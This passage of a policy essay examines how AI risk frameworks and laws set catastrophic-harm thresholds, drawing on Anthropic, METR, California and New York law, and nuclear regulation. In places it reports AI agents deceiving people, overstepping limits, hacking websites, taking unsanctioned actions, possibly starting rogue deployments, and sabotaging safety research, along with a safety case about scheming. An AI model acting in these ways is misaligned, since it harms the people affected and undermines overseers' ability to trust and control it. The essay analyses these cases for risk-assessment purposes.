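- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to undo once it starts.

The Forum sees a consensus forming around three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Ten years of AI-driven unemployment could cost far more than tens of billions of dollars, but it would probably fail the last test because it would be slow and perhaps reversible.

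Anthropic first considers how much damage a threat could do and how likely that damage is, sometimes by making a rough estimate of expected damages and sometimes by reasoning informally. It then asks whether AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies and background conditions. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or not very damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. Finally, it gives a threat higher priority if work on it would help with other threats or if there would be little early warning of it.

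Sabotage shows how Anthropic applies these tests. AI's role is clear because the AI system itself does the damage. Sabotage could do nearly as much damage as the catastrophes it would make more likely. Anthropic would consider sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. It would consider sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though much would still depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Work on sabotage would also give the company early practice with problems it expects to face later. The historical record is short, but by February Anthropic had seen no incident that suggested a viable attempt at sabotage, and it was already using its models widely in its own research, sometimes without human operators.

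The two lists of criteria are similar but lead to different results. The Forum's three areas include cyberattacks, while Anthropic's four priorities in February were known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic's first test also has no minimum severity. A fraud that costs $5 million each time could score highly on expected damages if it happened often enough. The company's decision to limit these reports to catastrophes is what excludes such a fraud, so the criteria can't by themselves justify that limit.

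A short list can also give false comfort. thezvi complains that Anthropic names eight pathways, explains why each is under control, and concludes that the overall risk is low. The company had already thought about those eight, so its success with them is little evidence about a ninth. The blogger points to a test in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. In three incidents, they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. In August, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. So incidents that fell short of catastrophe changed the result of an assessment that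 counts only catastrophic harm.

The Forum answers that the lists are not final. It says that "some developers" study how people use their models after release, or consult experts in areas their frameworks don't yet cover. These developers can then use the four features to decide whether to add a risk. This helps only if a company looks beyond its list.

### Whether extinction needs its own category

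The arguments for a high threshold support different thresholds. Irreversibility and Parfit's comparison favour one near extinction. The liability argument supports a lower one, because liability starts to fail once the damage exceeds what a company could pay, which might be tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The need for focus is a reason to keep the list short, which is possible at any threshold.

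Some people hold that only extinction or a permanent loss of human control differs in kind from other harms. They dislike the word "catastrophic" because it can cover both a bank's loss of $500 million and the end of humanity. An AI system that causes trouble for a civilisation may also differ in kind from one that could overthrow it, and may need different safeguards. For example, a filter that stops a novice from getting instructions for a biological weapon doesn't stop a model from deceiving the people who train it. If a company reports progress on "catastrophic risk", readers can't tell which problem it means.

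They also suspect companies of choosing the milder word to avoid talking about extinction. Anthropic's definition does mention "existential threats", but groups them with a destabilisation of global systems that humanity might survive. Anthropic has also lowered its threshold for new biological weapons while using the same word. In February 2026 it was concerned with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but by July comparable damage was enough.

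An essay from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, makes the opposite complaint about Bostrom's work. Its author thinks a disaster that kills much of humanity is a better starting point than one that kills everyone, because it is much more likely. Someone who accepts the estimate Rendall cites could reply that the partial disaster would have to be about a million times more likely than extinction to matter as much, but someone who counts only the deaths would agree with the essay.

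The broader word also has practical advantages. People can work together to prevent catastrophes without first agreeing on whether AI could cause extinction. And an AI system that couldn't do half a billion dollars of damage probably couldn't end civilisation either, so a lower threshold should catch the most dangerous systems along with many others. This assumes that the most dangerous systems wouldn't deliberately avoid small harms until they were strong enough to cause large ones.

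Lawmakers also have reason to prefer a low threshold because it is enforceable. Investigators can count 50 casualties or add up a billion dollars of losses, and they can compare the result with many past accidents of that size. If a law covered only extinction, nobody could enforce it afterward, and beforehand a developer could always argue that the danger was too speculative to assess. Even Anthropic, whose own policy uses a much higher threshold, prefers California's definition for federal law.

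Most of the arguments for assessing only catastrophes don't apply at California's low threshold, though. Society can recover from an incident that kills 51 people, courts can deal with it, and a large AI company could pay a billion dollars in damages. A supporter of that threshold who is mainly worried about extinction therefore has to believe that developers who look for ways a model could kill 50 people will also find the ways it could kill everyone.

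## The case for assessing intermediate harms

Assessors have three separate reasons to look below the catastrophic threshold. Mid-scale harms hurt people whether or not a catastrophe follows, and they might also combine into one. Some precursor events can also be measured today, although there is no direct way to measure the chance of a catastrophe. These reasons favour assessing different things.

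### Harms that matter in themselves

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that AI was already doing harm, which people could reduce without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. They also thought that a person using AI would be able to do any given kind of damage long before a rogue AI could do it alone. Finally, they asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it wouldn't do the hard work of addressing the risks it already faced.

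The editors of *Nature* took a similar position that year. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their complaint that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Urgency and severity are different, though. Mass unemployment could be enormous and already under way, while the first $200 million attack by an AI agent might be years off. The critics are arguing for attention to harms happening now, which fall below the catastrophic threshold mostly because AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophe.

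Part of their argument is also out of date. In 2023, Lazar and his co-authors thought most signatories of the statement expected runaway AI to require a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Less than three years later, METR judged that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. Such deployments are far less serious than extinction, but METR's finding makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a distant problem. The point about present victims holds however distant that problem is.

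A simpler version of the argument does not depend on a view about timing. Harm is bad for the person who suffers it, however small the incident. As in the earlier fraud example, many small losses can total more than a billion dollars even if none comes near California's threshold.

Leaving out intermediate harms can make a risk look smaller than it is. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the expected harm from misaligned behaviour it already knew about was low. thezvi thought this was reasonable only if the claim was limited to catastrophic harm, because Anthropic's definition of risk did not count "lots of smaller harm".

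Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

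Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the critics were right, people who had read about existential risk should have given immediate harms lower ratings. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines in the first experiment to use each measure and in the third experiment, which was the largest, with 4,800 participants.

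| Rating | First experiment to use the measure | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

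The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. Only the impact rating moved in the direction that critics predict, falling by 0.42. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and the larger experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones.

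This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present harms. It's much weaker evidence about risk assessment, because a team with 1,000 hours has to divide them between harms such as bioweapons and fraud, while a newspaper reader can worry about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, or to regulators' attention. Settling that would require studying budgets and staff time rather than opinions.

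It may also be easier to win support for assessing nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. In their tests, concern about AI rose more in response to messages about everyday subjects such as jobs, relationships or mental health. That fits the surveys in which Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues. A government that assessed job losses alongside bioweapons might find it easier to get both assessments funded, although a cause's popularity is weak evidence of how much harm is at stake.

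### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

Someone who cares only about catastrophes still has a reason to study smaller harms if they can cause one. Most writing about existential risk from AI describes what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses:

- **Decisive risk.** An abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system that escapes human control.
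- **Accumulative risk.** Many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to cope, until some further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect can be irreversible. The final shock can be small enough that a country with working institutions might recover from it in a week.

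The reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance can spread to other parts of a system, which amplify it until the whole system shifts into a different state. Engineers and economists have often seen the early stages of this process. For example, the failure of one power station can overload others, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades.

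To apply this to AI, Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Household devices, AI assistants and city services all share data, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh describes several kinds of harm in this world, and they could join up in many ways. One possible chain is:

1. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors and steal their owners' identities. Each victim loses a few thousand dollars.
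2. The criminals link the hacked devices into a network that can flood other computers with traffic. They use it to attack a power grid, and a region loses electricity for two days.
3. Fake videos and messages are so common by now that people can't tell a real emergency announcement from a forgery, and relief work slows down.
4. The government responds with more surveillance. Citizens resist, so it watches them more closely, and they trust it less.
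5. A second blackout, no worse than the first, comes when many people are out of work and few believe anything officials tell them. Order breaks down, and the government can't restore it.

An assessor who counted only single incidents that caused a billion dollars or more in damage might examine both blackouts and reasonably conclude that a country could recover from either. That assessor would leave out the identity thefts and fake videos, even though their effect on the country between the two blackouts made the second so much worse than the first.

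*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues for a related model, the polycrisis, which consists of three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and lower wages. The second is that these harms will interact, making them much worse together than the sum of their separate effects. The third is that the result will be bad enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, which for Bales includes a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

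The second claim matters most for how people carry out assessments. Suppose that cyberattacks alone would do 20 units of harm and disinformation alone would do 10, but the two together would do 100. An assessor who studied each harm separately would report a total of 30 and miss the other 70. Lowering the severity threshold would bring more harms into the assessment, but it wouldn't fix this problem unless assessors also studied how the harms interact.

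Bales assumes a world in which no single government or company dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. So someone who finds a rogue superintelligence far-fetched could still take a polycrisis seriously. The assumption about pace looks the least safe, given how quickly AI has advanced since Bales finished the paper in February 2025. But he argues that even if the assumptions held only for a short period, it could be important to get through that period well.

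Neither paper gives a probability. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, and Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He compares this to NASA studying how a mission could fail without having to prove that it will. He deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as by strengthening cyber defence more than attack. One harm can also prevent another, since a company that suffers a small attack may fix the flaw that a larger one would have exploited. Thought experiments can't settle the empirical question of whether smaller harms predict disasters.

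Slow damage also gives people time to notice and correct it, which is why Bostrom treated recoverable harms differently. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but thinks society could still become more fragile overall. Climate change suggests this is possible, because decades of warning have not stopped it.

Even if the accumulative view is right, it doesn't justify assessing every mid-scale harm. Kasirzadeh accepts that many social risks have no existential implications. A fraud that costs a bank $5 million probably does little to weaken a country. Damage to power grids, courts, elections or trust in official information could weaken it much more, even if the financial loss is the same. An assessor can't separate these two kinds of harm with a threshold in deaths or dollars, at any level.

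### Nuclear regulators' substitutes for deaths

Precursor events can be easier to measure than the disasters they might lead to, and US nuclear regulation has relied on this for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants nuclear plants to add no significant risk to any individual, and to be about as safe for society as other ways of generating electricity, or safer. It expresses these goals as numerical limits on people's risk of dying soon after an accident or later from cancer.

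Checking a plant against those limits directly is laborious. An analyst has to estimate how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it, how many people live there and how quickly they could leave. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, describes such estimates as more complex and resource-intensive than two substitutes that engineers commonly use:

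| Measure | What it counts | Guideline per reactor | Stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | Accidents that badly damage the reactor's fuel | 1 in 10,000 per year | Later deaths from cancer |
| Large early release frequency | Large escapes of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety | 1 in 100,000 per year | Prompt deaths |

A country with 100 reactors, all at these limits, would average one case of core damage per century and one large early release per thousand years.

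Core damage may not hurt anyone: about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no detectable effect on public health. Engineers still treat core damage as very serious because they know what can follow. Suppose it would give someone who lives nearby a 1-in-250 chance of later dying from cancer. If core damage occurred at the guideline frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, that person's risk would be 1 in 2.5 million per year. Once regulators have worked out a cautious figure for the risk of death after core damage, engineers can concentrate on the likelihood of core damage itself, which depends on pumps, valves and backup power that they can inspect.

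The two measures also reflect different defences. The NRC has used subsidiary objectives to set minimum standards for both preventing accidents and limiting their effects, so that a plant keeps several barriers in working order. Under these standards, a strong containment building doesn't make up for a reactor that is likely to melt. Deaths remain the ultimate concern, however, and NRC staff described core damage frequency as subsidiary to the health objectives (NRC 1998).

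A substitute works only for the technology it was designed for. American regulators developed these two for water-cooled reactors, and "core damage" means little for some newer designs, whose fuel is already liquid. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the NRC's work on advanced-reactor rules, which could adopt a more comprehensive measure that suits any design. AI systems change much faster than reactors, so a good substitute for AI harm might need replacing within a few years.

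### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, has a similar two-part structure. METR considered whether agents inside the four companies could start a rogue deployment, and then how well that deployment would withstand different levels of security and monitoring, but did not estimate deaths or damage.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it describes agents that could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies'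 monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although its quality varied.

METR also used this evidence to set an upper limit, concluding that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this limit to rise substantially within months.

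A rogue deployment that the company can shut down is a bit like a melted core inside an intact containment building, in that one defence has failed while another still works. The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers have estimated frequencies, while METR says only "plausibly". Nobody knows what share of robust rogue deployments would end in catastrophe, which would be the equivalent of the 1-in-250 figure in the nuclear example. Without that share, an assessor can't turn METR's finding into expected deaths.

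The assessment was also voluntary. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could redact that information afterwards. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the published report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

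Counting precursor events can show whether a safeguard works, even without a link to deaths. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs in the AISI tests described earlier. If AISI added a safeguard and saw one such case in the next 122 runs, it would have good evidence of an improvement. AISI could not judge the safeguard by counting AI catastrophes, because there would be none before or after the change.

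### How Anthropic values sabotage

Anthropic tries to supply the missing explanation of how a precursor event could lead to a catastrophe. Its February 2026 report defined sabotage as an AI model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that "raises the risk of future catastrophic outcomes". For example, a model might alter the results of AI safety research. Nobody would be hurt at the time, but the altered results might later lead the company to release a dangerous system that it believes is safe.

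The 50% increase in Anthropic's example, mentioned earlier, is proportional, so a 2% chance of a global catastrophe becomes 3%, not 52%. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill a billion people:

| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Without sabotage | 2% | 20 million |
| With sabotage | 3% | 30 million |
| Added by sabotage | 1 percentage point | 10 million |

Anthropic estimated the added harm at half of the baseline. These figures apply only if the sabotage happens. If there were only a 1-in-1,000 chance of it, the expected harm would be 10,000 deaths, which is still ten times the number needed for the top level of the UK's risk register.

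The ratio of one half doesn't depend on the 2% chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 0.2%, sabotage would add a million expected deaths instead of 10 million, but that would still be half of the lower baseline. Anthropic can therefore compare sabotage with its other threats without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. This comparison doesn't give an absolute figure, and the 50% is only an illustration. An engineer can work out how a broken pump affects a reactor, but there is no comparable way to calculate how much one altered experiment changes the odds of a global catastrophe.

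This method also gives no weight to damage that doesn't affect the chance of a catastrophe, even if an AI agent ruined $200 million of research. So Anthropic's reasoning supports assessing precursor events, but it doesn't support counting mid-scale harms for the sake of their victims.

Anthropic has since changed how it describes the outcomes that sabotage might lead to. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) referred to "later catastrophic outcomes", and the February report kept the word "catastrophic". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a model called Claude Mythos Preview instead used the phrase "future significantly harmful outcomes", as did Anthropic's threat model by August 2026.

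Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained the change. The April threat model uses the new phrase without comment, and the changelog of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention it. The version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in July still refers to "a later global catastrophe".

Read literally, the new wording would cover many mid-scale harms, but other parts of the reports suggest a narrower scope. In April, Anthropic still gave a 50% increase in the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe" as its example of what it was prioritising. It also narrowed the threat model by excluding "honest mistakes", after the February version had included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". In August, thezvi objected to the same exclusion, arguing that recent failures at OpenAI, which led to the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, had mostly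 done incidental harm.

The August report also defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that safeguards fail to prevent. A $200 million data breach is "significantly harmful" in plain English, but it would probably add nothing to that total unless it made a catastrophe more likely.

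## The case against any single threshold

People who assess only catastrophes and people who also assess lesser harms can both use a single severity threshold, set at different levels. Some critics object to any single threshold because it discards information an assessor needs. They also find faults in the thresholds that laws and companies use, and some of these faults would be easier to fix than others.

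### Rankings that change with the threshold

Suppose a government wants to compare two AI systems. Each year, System A has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 60 people. System B has a 50% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million. For simplicity, assume that B never causes both in the same year. The table shows the yearly chance that each system passes each of three possible thresholds.

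| Threshold | System A | System B | Which looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 deaths | 1% | 50.5% | B, by about 50 times |
| 50 deaths | 1% | 0.5% | A, by 2 times |
| 1,000 deaths | 0% | 0.5% | B, and A looks harmless |

A's expected deaths are 0.6 per year, which is 1% of 60. B's are 5,020, with 20 from the ordinary accidents and 5,000 from the disaster. An official who used a threshold of 50 deaths would conclude that A was twice as dangerous, although B would kill more than 8,000 times as many people on average. Any threshold above 40 and up to 60, including California's, leads to this error.

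A threshold of 30 puts the systems in the right order, but for a poor reason. Nearly all of B's 50.5% chance of exceeding it comes from the accidents that kill 40 people. If engineers prevented the disaster, B's expected deaths would fall from 5,020 to 20, but its chance of exceeding the threshold would fall only to 50%. With a threshold of 1,000, engineers could eliminate the accidents that kill 40 people every other year without changing B's chance of exceeding it.

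This example is contrived, and a reversal can happen only if the two exceedance curves cross. If B were at least as likely as A to exceed every level of harm, no threshold could make A look worse. Nobody knows how often the curves of real AI systems cross, but some might. A freely available model that helps with thousands of frauds could be more likely to cause at least a small loss, while a closely guarded model that does AI research could be more likely to cause a very large one.

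Risk analysts have had a similar argument about risk matrices, which are tables that combine ratings of how often a hazard occurs and how bad it is, often into a colour such as green or red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

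A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might have two ratings for likelihood, split at 10% a year, and two for severity, split at 50 deaths. A hazard with an 11% chance of killing 60 people gets the higher rating for both. A hazard with a 9% chance of killing 10,000 people gets the higher rating only for severity, so it ranks lower, even though it has 900 expected deaths a year and the first has 6.6. Cox found that when the more severe hazards are also less frequent, as disasters usually are, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A severity threshold resembles a matrix with two severity ratings, although an assessor who states likelihood as a number loses less information than one who also sorts likelihood into bands.

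Statisticians face the same problem when they split a continuous measurement in two, such as recording blood pressure only as "high" or "normal". If two measurements both follow a bell curve, splitting one at its middle weakens their correlation by about 20%, while splitting it so that only 1% of cases count as high weakens the correlation by about 73%. Harm from AI probably doesn't follow a bell curve, so these figures won't carry over exactly, but a catastrophic threshold always separates out rare cases, which is the kind of split that weakens correlations most.

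A defender of a single threshold can answer that it is meant for screening, not ranking. California's law doesn't require anyone to decide which of two systems is worse. A developer has to consider whether its own model poses a foreseeable and material risk of passing the threshold, and both A and B might. That answer works for California, but other people do compare risks by their chance of passing a threshold. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5, but their estimated chances of causing a catastrophe were 21.5% and 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be noise. Even so, someone who saw only the chances of catastrophe would not learn that the experts rated the two risks as equally severe on average.

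A single threshold can also be defended as simple. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) is mostly a critique, but it lists reasons why matrices are popular, including that people find them intuitive and recommend them when there is little or no data. Much the same is true of a threshold. An assessor might be able to judge whether a system could plausibly kill 50 people, but nobody could measure a 0.5% chance of a million deaths. In this example, however, ignorance about the disaster doesn't justify the threshold of 50, because B's expected deaths would still be 33 times A's even if the disaster were impossible.

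### How much money counts as a death

Most numerical definitions of catastrophe have one figure for people and another for money, and an outcome counts as catastrophic if it reaches either. Dividing the money figure by the number of people gives the exchange rate each definition implies. The table uses 2,000 for "thousands" of people and $200 billion for "hundreds of billions" of dollars in OpenAI's own policy.

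| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy | 2,000 dead or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |
| California and New York | 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| California's bill in July 2025 | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, either end of their range | 10,000 or 10 million dead | $10 billion or $10 trillion | $1 million |
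| Saeri and colleagues, top level | 1 million dead | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest rate is 1,000 times the lowest. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation uses a "value of a statistical life" of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This is the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer death. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they value one statistical life at $14.2 million.

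California's casualty and dollar thresholds match fairly well for deaths. At the official value per death, 50 deaths are equivalent to $710 million, which is not far from $1 billion. The match is worse for serious injuries, which the law counts the same as deaths but economists normally value at a fraction of a death. When the legislature cut the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 and left the dollar threshold unchanged, the implied value per death rose from somewhat below the official value to somewhat above it.

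In the other definitions, the death and financial thresholds match less closely. At the official rate, OpenAI's threshold of 2,000 deaths is equivalent to about $28 billion, so a purely economic disaster has to be about seven times as bad as a deadly one before it counts. The mismatch is much larger and in the opposite direction on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, where a million deaths would be equivalent to $14.2 trillion, 142 times the financial threshold for the same level.

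This makes the survey's results harder to interpret. If world cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, as Anterola and colleagues assume, and AI raised that by 4%, the added losses would reach $100 billion within five years. An expert thinking of such losses could reasonably give a high probability of "catastrophic" harm without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one type of harm and neglected others, perhaps because money was easy to quantify. Their scale also equates a person with different amounts of money at different levels. The "substantial" level starts at one casualty or $1 million, which is ten times more per person than at the top level.

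The number of deaths equivalent to a fixed dollar figure also changes over time. Using the department's value for 2012, $9.1 million, a billion dollars was equivalent to about 110 deaths. For 2025, it was about 70. If the value keeps growing at the same average rate, it will reach $20 million in about ten years, and California's two figures will briefly be equivalent.

There are reasons to tolerate some mismatch. The official value comes from small risks spread over many people, and a society might reasonably pay more per person to avoid 10,000 deaths at once. A large financial loss may also stand in for harm that is difficult to count, such as the deaths that follow when a hospital loses power. But the mismatches in OpenAI's policy and the survey are in opposite directions, so no single reason of this kind can justify both.

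Someone who gave up thresholds would still have to put a dollar value on each death to add deaths to financial losses. Anterola and colleagues, who prefer expected harm, measure cyberattacks in dollars and biological attacks in casualties, partly because converting casualties would add "a contestable conversion parameter". Inconsistent units are therefore a fault in particular threshold definitions, and whoever writes those definitions could fix it by stating the value they place on a death, though few politicians would want to.

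### Harm spread over many incidents

California's threshold applies to a single incident, so it can exclude most of the harm a system does. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimated that offering a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public service would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. About $49.7 billion of that, or 73%, would come from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. At the FBI's average of about $19,000 per complaint, that is roughly 2.6 million separate crimes, each far below a billion dollars.

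These numbers are weak evidence about the real world. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, and they describe small crimes' large share of the total as a modelling choice, not an independent finding. They also assumed that AI does not help defenders, although they think defensive AI is most mature against these crimes. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from small crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and small crimes would account for about 40% of it. Even then, an assessor who looked only for billion-dollar incidents would miss more than $12 billion in harm a year.

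Some harms never arrive as an incident. If AI put a million people out of work over three years, for example, the harm would have no single date. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume that people put pragmatic safeguards in place, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, including environmental damage and a combination of inequality and unemployment.

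The definition of "critical harm" in New York's original RAISE Act had no wording that limited it to a single incident, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. If AI agents acting alone had committed crimes that killed 120 people in 40 separate attacks, the deaths could have been added together and passed the threshold of 100 deaths. Under California's definition, which New York later adopted, they would not be added together unless a court treated the attacks as one incident.

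It isn't always clear what counts as one incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, does not define "incident" on its own. Suppose that copies of one model, with no human in charge, extort $2 million from each of 1,000 hospitals in the same month, for a total of $2 billion. A prosecutor might call this one incident with 1,000 victims, while the developer's lawyers would call it 1,000 incidents.

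The rule does have a good purpose, which is to stop a product from counting as catastrophic merely because it is popular. A chatbot with a billion users would cause a billion dollars of harm if it cost each of them a dollar. Cars kill far more than 50 people a year in any large country, but most people don't think of each car maker as a catastrophic risk. Investigators can also calculate the damage from one event more easily than they can trace millions of small losses to the same model. A legislature that wanted to include accumulated harm could set a separate, much higher threshold for a year's total, just as insurers calculate losses both per event and per year.

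### When AI is one cause among several

An assessor also has to decide which deaths to attribute to an AI system. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version, unlike the current one, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. A model had to have "directly caused" the devastation, and the devastation had to be something that "wouldn't have occurred without it".

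Kasirzadeh objected that considering only direct causation leaves out too much. A race between countries to build advanced AI could make a war more likely even if no model takes part in the fighting. An attacker could also combine several models that each seemed safe alone. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating how models interact and tracing long chains of causes, but warned that such a simulator should not be the only safeguard and that predicting indirect effects over the long term would be enormously complex.

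The second condition can fail even when the cause is direct. Suppose a terrorist gets instructions for a nerve agent from two models, either of which would have been enough, and kills 200 people. Without one model, the terrorist would have used the other and the attack would still have occurred, so neither model meets the condition.

The phrase "materially contribute" in California's law avoids this problem because a harm can have several material contributors, but it leaves open how large a contribution must be. Suppose a model helps someone release a chemical weapon that kills 60 people, and the person would have had a 30% chance of succeeding without the model's help. The model contributed to all 60 deaths, which is over California's threshold of 50. An assessor measuring marginal risk would attribute only 42 expected deaths to the model, which is under the threshold. If the chance without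 the model were 10%, the figure would be 54, which is over. Nobody could estimate that chance precisely enough to be confident which side of the threshold the figure was on.

Lawmakers tried stricter wording in an earlier text of the bill, recorded in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Under that text, harm by a human attacker counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the attacker's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The definition in the amended law doesn't contain this test. The text from the New York State Senate instead preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible.

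Courts have long dealt with shared causes, as when workers had inhaled asbestos at several companies and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. Attribution would be just as hard without a threshold, because anyone who estimates the harm from AI has to compare it with a world without AI. But a threshold makes a mistake more serious. If an assessor who adds up expected harm puts the baseline chance at 30% when it is really 10%, the total is wrong by 12 deaths. With a threshold of 50, the same mistake removes the whole attack from the assessment.

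### Reviewing an undefined threshold

A company can avoid arguments about numbers by giving none, but then outsiders can't tell what its claims cover. Six reviewers ran into this problem when they each spent about one day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's safety case for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they say that external review isn't possible unless someone fully defines the property the developer claims, which here was the avoidance of severe harm.

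In other work, Google DeepMind had described only the two ends of the range of severity. It treated extinction as clearly severe and a crash by a self-driving car as not severe, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes and the company excluded any harm that happens regularly. This exclusion has a similar effect to the single-incident rule, since a system that killed one person every day might never count as causing severe harm.

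The reviewers therefore wrote the working definition mentioned earlier, whose thresholds include $1 billion of losses and 100 deaths. They based it on New York's law and a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, on which severe harm starts at 101 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds. Their death threshold follows the British scale, and they don't explain why they preferred it to New York's. They also based their definition of "severe" partly on New York's definition of "catastrophic", though "severe" is the milder word on most scales. Still, they needed some definition to start, and because they published theirs, readers can disagree with it.

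The reviewers' choice affected one of their main criticisms. Google DeepMind had argued that people who work under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers replied with two accidents that involved no stealth. One was the faulty CrowdStrike update described earlier. In the other, in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes.

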